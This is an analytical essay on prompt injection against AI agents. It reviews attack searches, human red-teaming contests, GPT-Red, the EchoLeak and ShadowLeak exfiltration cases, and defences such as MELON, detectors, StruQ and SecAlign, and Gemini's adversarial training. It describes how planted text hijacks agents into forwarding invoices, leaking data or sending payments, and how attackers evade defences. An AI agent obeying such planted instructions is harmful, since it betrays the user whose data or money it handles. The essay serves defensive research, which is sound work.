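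MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, to summarise whatever the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call must have come from the outside text rather than the user's request. In the carpenter's case, an agent that is only supposed to summarise the merchant's page has no reason to forward an invoice.

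MELON reduced the standard attack's success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. But a search that used no information about MELON still succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B, because it happened to find texts that the agent obeyed in the first run but not in the second. When the attacker knew the design, success rose to 95%. The search soon produced conditional instructions that applied to the user's real task but not to a summary.

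A secret helps here only if the attacker has to know it to get around the defence. MELON's second request could in principle change every time, but an attacker can tell the agent to act only when given the user's kind of task, and that condition doesn't depend on the second request's exact wording.

### People did better than the search

The human contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios, all using AgentDojo tasks, with various defences and models. The search attack succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in every one.

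That comparison favours people somewhat, because up to about 500 of them worked on each scenario, whereas the search ran once and its results vary a lot from run to run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Some defences in the contest also seemed to take more effort to beat than others. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when Spotlighting was added, probably more because of who took part and how often they resubmitted than because of Spotlighting. The published share is 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence, so the claim that people beat every challenge can be right only if fewer than one in 2,000 submissions succeeded in those cases.

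### Was the attacker too strong?

*The Attacker Moves Second* gave its attackers plenty of computing power and, in many tests, full knowledge of the defence, although few criminals have a team that can do reinforcement learning. It used strong attackers to find out whether a defence works at all, because a weak attacker's failure may only show the attacker's limits. Cryptographers also assume a strong attacker who knows how the system works. They do rely on limits to the attacker's computing power, but breaking a good cipher would take more than anyone has. A defence that falls after a day on a cluster of graphics processors can still be broken by an attacker who can pay for that time.

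I find this convincing as a standard for calling a defence secure, but it doesn't measure how likely the carpenter is to lose an invoice.

The search rarely needed its large budget. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. Feedback probably mattered more than the number of queries. The attacker saw the agent's responses and, for the detectors, the alarm and its confidence score. Anyone can download the three open detectors and see their scores, but an outsider who attacks by leaving a comment on a web page may see only the result, such as whether an invoice arrived.

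*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker much more like this stranger. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in use and can't see the agent's output. The attacker doesn't know the user's request either, so a single text has to work whatever the user asks. A language model writes a text, receives a count of how many of several user requests the text hijacked, proposes a reason it failed on the others and writes a new version. It has six rounds.

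Static tests made the defences look stronger than they were, even against this attacker. On an agent running on GPT-4o mini, PIGuard let through none of AgentDojo's standard attacks but 28.0% of the adapted ones. DataFilter, a model that removes suspicious passages, let through 12.6% of the standard attacks and 33.4% of the adapted ones. These rates are well below those for the stronger attacker, and they depend heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard let through only 4.6% of adapted attacks. Of the ten defences, those that restrict the agent's actions or track where data came from generally held up best.

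Ma and colleagues describe the attackers in the earlier study as having access to the model's weights. This overstates the difference between the two studies, because the earlier team used gradients against only one of the twelve defences.

A stronger model can resist a modest search without any added defence. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked GPT-5 on 80 AgentDojo pairs with a search that kept the most promising texts at each stage. About 5% of attempts succeeded, but over four separate searches, the best version of the attack succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs. It never worked in the travel application, which they had left out when preparing the attack, so an attacker who can't practise on a similar target may do much worse.

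### What changes after the first attempt

Repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed, and each may reveal something useful for the next. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated these two effects. They wrote 21 scenarios, such as a support assistant that must not include a certain code in its replies, and had three models play both attacker and defender. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the defender started fresh each time, like an agent serving a new user.

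| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The columns show the share of 315 contests that each defending model had lost by that round. Across all three models, attackers won only 0.3% of contests in the first round, so a test that stopped there would have found almost nothing. At that rate, 15 rounds would have produced wins in at most about 5% of contests, but attackers won 11.4%, and the rates were still rising at the end.

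A separate experiment on three scenarios gives more direct evidence that attackers learn from earlier attempts. Attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and none when they could not. Giving the defender a memory lowered the attacker's win rate from 57% to 31%, which suggests that an agent could benefit from records of recent attacks on other users.

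Replaying attacks that had worked on one model was a poor way to find another model's weaknesses. When Jain and colleagues reran successful attack sequences, 67% of trials succeeded on the model the attacks had originally beaten, compared with 12% on the other two models. Testing a new model with attacks collected on an older one can therefore make the new model look safer than it is.

A simple prompting defence partly worked. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's prompt, instructing it to trust the main material over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's win rate fell from 41% to 26%. The added paragraph eliminated wins in two scenarios where the attacker had pretended to have authority, but made no difference in one where the defender leaked a password.

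These figures are rough. The scenarios involve no real tools, most combinations of scenario and models had only five contests, and a broader check for forbidden text raises total wins from 108 to 152. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, slightly higher than the figures from the later version in the table.

### How much do twelve failures prove?

The twelve results in *The Attacker Moves Second* can't be used to rank the defences. The team mostly tested each defence as its designers had, so a successful attack meant a forbidden answer for one, a fixed phrase for another and a completed tool call for a third. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence.

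Twelve failures out of twelve do not show that every defence fails. The team left out agents that settle their plan before reading outside text, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The defences they tested either rely on a model to resist or recognise an attack, or try to detect when the model is following one. The evidence that these kinds of defence fail is strong, because the team covered several quite different ideas, and Zhan and colleagues got similar results with other models and another benchmark.

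Static tests failed to predict how the agent defences would perform against adaptive attackers, as had happened with the ICLR 2018 image defences. The record for agent defences is in one way worse, because most designers of the thirteen image defences broken in 2020 had at least tried adaptive attacks of their own.

### What a detector is still worth

The team recommends detectors as a useful but limited part of a defence, because they are easy to install and block careless or opportunistic attacks. For example, a spammer who sends the same planted instruction to a million mailboxes may not bother to test it against every product.

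Detectors also give some protection against an attacker who adapts. On GPT-4o mini, the attack by Ma and colleagues succeeded in 52.4% of cases with no defence, 28.0% with PIGuard and 15.4% with Protect AI. But the detectors also raise false alarms, and both reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half on every model tested. A company might accept that loss in an agent that only sorts incoming mail, but probably not in one that has to answer it.

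A detector's value also depends on how much the user leaves to the agent. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks on this basis. In some, the user specifies the whole action, such as a change to a given address. In others, the user tells the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list at some URL. PIGuard let through 17.3% of adapted attacks on the fully specified tasks and 54.2% on the open-ended ones. An agent told to carry out a list has to take instructions from it, and an attacker can add an entry in the same style as the rest.

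## How does attacking text differ from attacking images?

Defences for agents have failed in much the same way as defences for image classifiers, but attacking text is a different problem from attacking images. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper by Rando and colleagues, appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers six areas of research on language models, including prompt injection, and argues that the problems are now harder to define, solve and evaluate than they were with classifiers. Most of its points hold for prompt injection, but an attack program that OpenAI described in July 2026 has weakened one of them, and some of the differences between text and images help the defender.

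### An attacker who may write anything

Prompt injection has no counterpart to the perturbation bound, and one is hard to imagine. The bound limits how far an altered image can be from the original, but a stranger who writes a new comment has no original to stay close to. The best-founded defences for images, randomised smoothing and adversarial training, relied on that limit. For a comment, the set of permitted changes would contain every text that fits on the page, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of building a principled defence on such a set.

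Researchers can still limit where an attacker writes. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attack program, which may change only one tool result or a few unimportant files. Its attacks must sometimes also fit a given length or format. These rules match fairly closely what a stranger can do, but they don't restrict the wording.

Success can also be hard to define. Suppose the carpenter tells her assistant to do whatever the merchant's page requires for returning some timber, and the page includes a request to email a copy of the invoice. The assistant should comply if the merchant wrote the request, but not if a stranger wrote it in a comment and gave another address. A tester therefore has to decide what the user meant to allow, and whose instructions she meant to accept, before counting anything as an attack.

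### Why gradients help less with text

The number of possible inputs alone doesn't make text hard to attack. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹⁰⁰ different strings, too many to try. A CIFAR-10 photograph has far more permitted versions, about 10³⁷⁸⁰, yet projected gradient descent finds a harmful one in a few dozen steps. This works because, unlike a token, a pixel's brightness can change a little at a time, and the gradient at each step gives the direction of the next change.

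Text can't be changed in the tiny steps used to attack images. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, so an attacker who has the weights can compute a gradient for those numbers. But following the gradient leads to numbers that match no token, and the nearest token may have quite a different effect.

GCG, the token search that Zou and colleagues introduced, replaces one token at a time and checks the result. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a string of 20 tokens has about 2 million variants that differ from it in one token and about 1.9 trillion that differ in two. A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck when an improvement requires changing two at once. For example, to get from "New York" to "Los Angeles", it would have to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles", and a model may not respond to either.

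Recent methods work better than Rando and colleagues suggest when they call this kind of optimisation "extremely inefficient and close to random search". Panfilov and colleagues had AI agents design attack algorithms, some of which succeeded against an open safety model on up to 80% of new harmful requests, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. Algorithms that the agents developed on unrelated models also worked for prompt injection against Meta SecAlign. However, these attacks need the target's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial agents. Hofer and colleagues cite a large attack contest in which attacks transferred poorly between open models and the leading commercial ones.

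Attacking an agent is also difficult because the agent may call several tools before it does what the attacker wants, and an attacker who can't see those steps doesn't know which one went wrong.

### What people find and token searches miss

Programs were much better than people at finding adversarial images, since nobody can work out by hand how to adjust 3,072 brightness values. Rando and colleagues argue that the strongest attacks on text, by contrast, often come from human experts.

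Their main evidence is a 2024 jailbreak study by Li, Han and colleagues, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Experienced testers tried to get 240 kinds of harmful answer from a small Llama model protected by one of three published defences. Up to three people tried each request, for at most 30 minutes each. They succeeded on 52% to 88% of the requests, depending on the defence. Six automated attacks, counted together, succeeded on 8% to 68%. The human success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher, depending on the defence.

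The comparison isn't quite fair, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because people could hold a conversation with the model, while the programs had to succeed with a single message. The extra turns probably explain some of the gap, and a stranger who leaves a comment on a web page doesn't get them either.

Still, it makes sense that people would do better than a token search, because they search among ideas. An attacker whose comment has failed might next pose as the merchant's accounts department, which changes dozens of words at once and produces a sensible text. A search that changes one token at a time is very unlikely to reach that text, because most of the versions in between are nonsense.

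A program that uses a language model to write attacks can also search among ideas. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, such a program succeeded in 69% of the shared scenarios, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. GPT-Red has since done better than people in another set of scenarios. Wallace and colleagues trained it by having it attack a range of models that were learning to resist. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the target, reads what the target did and revises the text.

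To compare programs with people, the researchers took scenarios from a prompt-injection contest held in late 2025 and replaced the contestants' texts with new attacks that programs wrote against GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote one attack per scenario, without testing it, did about as well as the contestants. It did better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still, succeeding in far more scenarios than the contestants had.

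The contest had already set the attacker's goal and where the text would go. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. GPT-Red also often received the target's token probabilities, which a stranger posting text on a merchant's page would never see. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of the same type.

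Attack programs that need less computation have also become quite effective. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a program that collects a library of attack strategies and applies them to new models without further training. With only about ten queries per case, it succeeded in 53.3% of AgentDojo cases against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built it partly because attackers trained by reinforcement learning often do badly against models they weren't trained against. GPT-Red's development suggests why. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, and adding more defenders made it look for each one's particular weakness.

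So the advantage that Rando and colleagues saw in people probably came from working in ordinary language, which programs can now do too. Defenders had evidence that a standard attack on images comes close to the worst case, but nobody seems to have such evidence for text, where stronger attackers have kept finding more attacks that work. A defence that survives today's best attack on text has therefore passed a weaker test than an image classifier that survives projected gradient descent.

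### Trouble with the scoring

Many studies of language models use a second model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues point out that the judge can be wrong and that an attacker may be able to fool it. If a defence screens outputs with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same attacks, and the defence then gets a near-perfect score because those attacks aren't counted as successes.

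Testers of prompt injection can often check whether an attack worked without a judge. AgentDojo, for example, compares the mailbox before and after the agent runs. This makes the tests less realistic, because somebody has to build each simulated application and write a program to check each task, so the tests cover few of the things people ask agents to do.

Closed models are another obstacle, because developers change them without announcing it. A researcher whose attack stops working can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the developer has added a filter for that wording. Rando and colleagues also complain that few open models work well enough as agents for others to repeat an experiment, but their source is from 2024, and the shortage has probably eased.

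### Where text helps the defender

A short text gives an attacker far fewer choices than an image does. Attacks on images add up tiny effects from thousands of brightness values, but a comment of 20 tokens has only 20 things to change. A short comment that works usually does so because the model treats it as a request, which gives a defender something to recognise. GCG's gibberish is an exception. The defender's advantage shrinks as the text gets longer. At about 750 tokens, or roughly a page, an attacker has as many possible strings as there are permitted versions of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

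The attacker also controls less of the input. In most image research the attacker can change every pixel, but the stranger can't change the carpenter's request or the developer's instructions, and usually doesn't know what either contains.

Perhaps the most useful difference is that an unauthorised action can be quite easy to check for. A program can compare the address on an outgoing message with the addresses the carpenter has used before. No such program exists for images, because a program that could reliably tell whether a picture shows a cat would itself be the classifier researchers were trying to build. The address check is less useful against an attacker who wants the agent to give a false answer. If the comment makes the assistant report the wrong delivery date, the message still goes to the right customer and nothing in the mailbox looks odd.

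Developers can also restrict an agent's permissions, so that the stranger gains little by fooling the model.

### Is the pessimism justified?

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their own position. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. In reply, Rando and colleagues say they don't object to attacks on real systems where the possible harm is clear. But they think researchers who want to understand the problem should study small, exact versions of it, because a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving the full problem. That conclusion is doubtful for agents, because a small version may well leave out the carpenter's approval and other limits on what the agent can do. Those limits could make the full problem more manageable than the model's part of it.

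Others say that language models have the easier task, because a chatbot only has to avoid giving instructions for explosives in every context, while a classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues answer that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that people can split a harmful request into harmless questions. The objection also fails for prompt injection, because an agent, like a classifier, has to get the right answer in each context. It should forward an invoice when the carpenter asks for it but not when the stranger does.

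A third objection is that several layers of protection may make failures rare enough. The paper grants that such systems have protected users, but warns that complicated and secret ones are hard for outsiders to test, and that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches. This is a good reason to let outsiders test the layers, but not a reason to do without them.

Finally, newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but think that the worst case has barely improved. That is a much milder claim than the one in their title, that there has been no progress. Progress on typical attacks helps the carpenter, since most people who leave comments on a timber merchant's page won't have tested them on a copy of her assistant.

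### Did anyone need an invisible change?

Hardly anyone could name a real attacker who needed the small perturbations that researchers studied, a weakness that research on prompt injection doesn't share. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow, who had helped start the field, sorted attackers by what they may submit and looked for a real product or service to match each kind. Prompt injection came later, so the last column of the table extends their scheme to cover it.

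| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | A comparable prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody can detect | None found | Faint pixel changes to a product photo that a marketplace inspects |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirated boxing match that evades a copyright filter and is still watchable | An instruction added to a product listing that still has to sell the product |
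| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that fools a camera without alarming the guards | An email that the user may read before the assistant does |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware | A planted request that has to get past a detector and still work |
| Anything at all | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone | Text on a page that only agents read |

More than fifty papers on defences had used rules closest to the first row. Their usual example was a stop sign, subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway. The usual bounds also did not measure what people notice, since shifting a picture sideways by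 one pixel is almost invisible but changes many brightness values by far more than 8/255.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of such attacks. They searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined pages from a security company whose phishing detector used image classifiers. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

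The 100 pages confused the detector with simple tricks, such as blurred, cropped or stretched logos and altered company names, some of which phishers have used for decades. The researchers concluded that the attackers had probably not computed gradients, though they admit they could be certain only by asking the attackers. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited their finding that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

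Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by the effort involved, since an attacker who can get the same result with less work will do so. They also warn against measuring effort in queries. In a contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winners used 320 queries, but they were a team of two and finished on the last of 42 days. One person working alone used 608 queries but finished in 12 days. Query counts for attacks on agents call for the same caution, because they leave out the time researchers spent designing the attack.

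Prompt injection takes little effort by comparison. It needs no gradients, and testers in the study by Li and colleagues took an average of between 13 and 17 minutes to achieve a successful jailbreak. Security professionals have noticed the difference. When researchers asked practitioners in 2022 about defences against adversarial machine learning, the general answer was "Why do so?" But *AutoPI* (2026) notes that prompt injection has topped the list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security organisation, since the first edition in 2023.

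### Demonstrations and crimes

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it could retrieve the email along with internal files, follow the instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. The employee's program then contacted that address automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking anything.

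The email got past Microsoft's injection detector because it read like an ordinary business request to a person. The attack also had to get past two ordinary software controls, a link filter and a rule about which outside addresses the program could contact. Fixing either could have stopped the attack even if the model had still obeyed the email.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a working product. "Weaponized" makes it sound more criminal than it was. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, and the public learned of it in June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. On a ten-point severity scale, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

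The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to a Gmail account. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's own servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers might not have detected the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no sign of a campaign against real users.

Researchers produced many more demonstrations in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four teams successfully attacked agents in ten days that July, including Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa got the assistant Grok to leak a user's personal data through a web page with disguised instructions. Grok was still vulnerable about two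 months after the first warning. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in OpenAI's office, which an AI agent ran as a small business. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50.

Criminals have begun to try prompt injection as well, but the evidence is thinner. Besides the phishing emails that Barracuda found, the security company Zscaler discovered live websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) adds that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. The websites are good evidence that someone wants to steal through AI agents, but they don't show that any agent has sent a payment.

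These cases fit the argument about how much effort attacks take. Real attackers seem to write plain instructions and hide them, with no sign that they run token searches or train models to write their attacks. With stop signs, that would have been a reason to ignore the research, since the easy attack had nothing to do with machine learning. With agents, the easy attack and the difficult one are both text that an agent reads. Once a researcher or a well-funded criminal has found wording that works on a popular assistant, anyone can copy it until the developer responds.

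In one case from December 2026, Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, to combat abuse of its services. The company has said it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). An agent that avoided every suspicious website could still have received those prompts, because they came from a large, well-known company.

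## Does training on attacks protect agents?

An agent can't rely on avoiding suspicious websites and wordings, so many developers train the model to follow its user and to treat instructions from anyone else only as information. Training on attacks was the defence that lasted for image classifiers. It also makes agents harder to hijack, sometimes much harder, but the gain depends heavily on the attacks used in training, and several well-known methods have used weak ones.

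### Whose instructions count

The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text returned by tools last. When two sources conflict, the model should obey the higher one, so a comment on a web page should never overrule the user. The model learns to follow this ranking in training, but nothing in the software enforces it.

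StruQ and SecAlign train models on a simpler version with only two ranks, instructions and data. In StruQ, the program marks each part with reserved symbols and deletes those symbols from outside text so an attacker can't forge them. The model trains on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the right answer doesn't follow it.

A developer could make such an example from the carpenter's case. The context holds her request to send a customer the delivery times, followed by the timber merchant's page. The developer first runs the model on the page without the stranger's comment and records its response, a message to the customer, then adds the comment and changes nothing else. The recorded message is still the right response because the comment should make no difference.

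Suppose that, with the comment present, the model has a 30% chance of writing the message, which is the right response, and a 60% chance of searching the mailbox for the invoice. StruQ's training raises the probability of the right response. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so raising the probability from 30% to 60% lowers the loss from 1.20 to 0.51.

SecAlign also uses the wrong response. Its training examples are pairs, here the message (g, for good) and the search for the invoice (b, for bad). Without a scaling constant, the usual loss for training on such pairs is

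−log σ( log[p(g)/p₀(g)] − log[p(b)/p₀(b)] ),

where p is the model's current probability for a response, p₀ is its probability before this training, and σ is the logistic function. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If p(g) rises to 60% and p(b) falls to 40%, the loss is 0.29. If p(b) falls to 6% instead, the loss is 0.05. StruQ's loss would be 0.51 either way, so SecAlign puts more direct pressure on the response that does the harm.

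The training set also needs examples in which the carpenter herself asks for the invoice. Otherwise the model may learn to distrust requests for invoices, wherever they come from. It may also learn to recognise the training attacks by how they sound instead of where they come from. Ye and colleagues found that models often rely on how a passage sounds.

### Attacks that stay the same

Training on attacks, for both images and text, gives the model an attacked input together with the right answer. For images, Mądry and colleagues also searched at every training step for a new worst-case attack on the current network. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that StruQ, SecAlign and its successor Meta SecAlign build their examples from templates or handwritten attacks, which don't change as the model improves.

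*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) still trains on attacks with fixed openings. It has a language model write short malicious instructions, then puts one of 750 openings, 20 of them from StruQ, in front of each. A model can learn to ignore instructions with these openings and still obey one with a new opening. Image classifiers trained on a weak one-step attack failed in a similar way. A search attack later succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases.

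Using a strong attack throughout training takes a lot of computation. Gradients don't pass through an agent's tool calls, so finding the attack requires a search that runs the agent repeatedly. He and colleagues calculate that two such searches on 420 test cases could take up to 209,160 runs for a single model, and training would need many more than 420 cases. Most developers who want stronger attacks therefore collect them before training begins, or train another model to write them.

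### Gemini before and after

Google collected its attacks with search programs. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who plants text in data that the agent will retrieve, to make the agent send out a secret from its context, such as the user's passport number. The attacker doesn't know the secret or the conversation, so the same text has to work on many users.

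The three most important programs are TAP and Actor-Critic, which write attacks in ordinary language, and Beam Search, which adds a string of apparently random tokens. A highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

Shi and colleagues first tested eight defences around Gemini 2.0, such as warnings in the prompt and detectors. Attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as unadapted ones in 16 of 24 combinations. In the other eight, the unadapted attacks did better, which the researchers compare to obfuscated gradients in vision.

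They then used the attack programs to prepare training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. They wrote varied conversations with many tools and kinds of private information.
2. They ran the attack programs on these conversations, then used the results to generate thousands more successful attacks.
3. They produced a safe response to each attack by adding a strong warning to the prompt, and discarded any response that still followed the attacker.

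The researchers trained Gemini to give the safe responses without the warning, and also used reinforcement learning on attacks. They included the email tool in training but held back the calendar tool to test whether the training also worked for a tool it hadn't covered. The table shows the share of test conversations in which each attack program's best text worked. The researchers ran the programs from scratch against each model.

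| Tool misused and attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. It fell by almost the same amount for each tool, which is good evidence that the model learned something more general than how to protect email. But TAP still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar tool.

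When Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 1,799 prompts with attacks made for Gemini 2.0, the attacks' success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only with these older attacks.

The two models differ in other ways besides this training, so the table doesn't measure the training's effect exactly. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to hijack with ordinary language. If so, the training helped more than the figures show.

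Gemini seemed to lose little performance from training on attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, whereas Mądry and colleagues' image classifier had lost about eight points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. A general leaderboard might not reveal a small loss on agent tasks, but Google did include the attack data in Gemini's regular training.

In at least one test, the warning gave more protection than the training. With the calendar tool, TAP succeeded in 10.8% of cases on Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% on Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5 with it. Because the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, it may also stop a user who wants to share some. Shi and colleagues think the warning probably works better in their simple tests, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call, than it would against longer attacks.

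The researchers who trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks conclude that such training is necessary but not sufficient, and they cite research on adversarial examples. That research mostly concerns small changes to images, so it supports their conclusion only by analogy. A more direct reason is that nobody can list every possible attack. The same programs supplied the attacks for both training and testing Gemini 2.5, so the results don't show how well it would resist a different kind of attack.

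### More attacks or more kinds of attack?

Training on more successful attacks doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. He et al. used two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 560 simulated cases. Both programs use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompt injections. RL-Hammer hijacked the agent in 33% of the cases and collected 4,282 successful attacks. PISmith hijacked it in 69% and collected 7,132.

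The researchers then trained separate copies of the agent on each collection. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to reproduce recorded safe behaviour, as in StruQ. In reinforcement learning, a copy acted on its own and earned a reward only if it finished the user's task without doing the attacker's. The researchers tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo cases, using one fixed attack and two search-based attacks, each allowed about 250 attempts per case.

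The table gives the success rate of whichever attack succeeded most often. The last column covers a third collection, which He and colleagues made with their own program, PIPETTE.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
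| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. But each case counts for 2.5 points, and the agents differed by only one case in two comparisons and by two cases in another. Only the first row shows a large gap, of eight cases. These results show that training on more attacks doesn't guarantee more protection, but not that a larger collection usually produces a weaker agent.

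He and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the attacks. Reinforcement learning rewards a program for every success, so the program tends to repeat the first trick that works. For example, it might write a thousand comments for the timber merchant's page, all falsely saying that the carpenter's question has been answered and that the next job is to forward the invoice. An agent trained on these comments may learn to recognise only that one trick. RL-Hammer and PISmith include incentives for variety, but these measure variety in wording. RL-Hammer's designers found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

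PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. One language model describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The program condenses these descriptions into 32 basic strategies and updates the list every 25 training steps. Another model then rates how fully the known strategies explain each new attack, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion. The extra reward is

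(1 if the attack succeeds, otherwise 0) × (1 − how well known strategies explain it).

A successful attack that scores 1 gets no bonus, even if its wording is new, while one that scores 0.25 gets a bonus of 0.75. A failed attack gets nothing, so the program can't get rewarded for writing nonsense.

The researchers measured variety by how well the strategies in each collection explained a set of attacks that none of the programs had produced. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. Training on PIPETTE's attacks also gave the lowest hijack rate in every row of the table. But PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of number. PISmith's result makes it unlikely that number alone explains the lower rates. The measure of variety relies on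 a language model's ratings, which nobody has checked against human judgement.

### Ignoring the comment but finishing the job

Training on attacks can also make an agent less useful. A chatbot can refuse a jailbreak, but the carpenter's assistant has to ignore the comment and still read the delivery times on the same page. Supervised fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks reduced the Llama agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 40% to 30%.

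PIPETTE has a second part to prevent this. The agent learns to check, before each action, whether the text it has just received contains instructions and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. Training then scores each token by comparing how likely it would have been if a note had told the agent to ignore the injection with how likely it would have been if a note had told the agent to obey. Training discourages the words of the invoice search because they are much more likely with the note to obey, and encourages the delivery times because they are more likely with the note to ignore. With this method, the Llama agent completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

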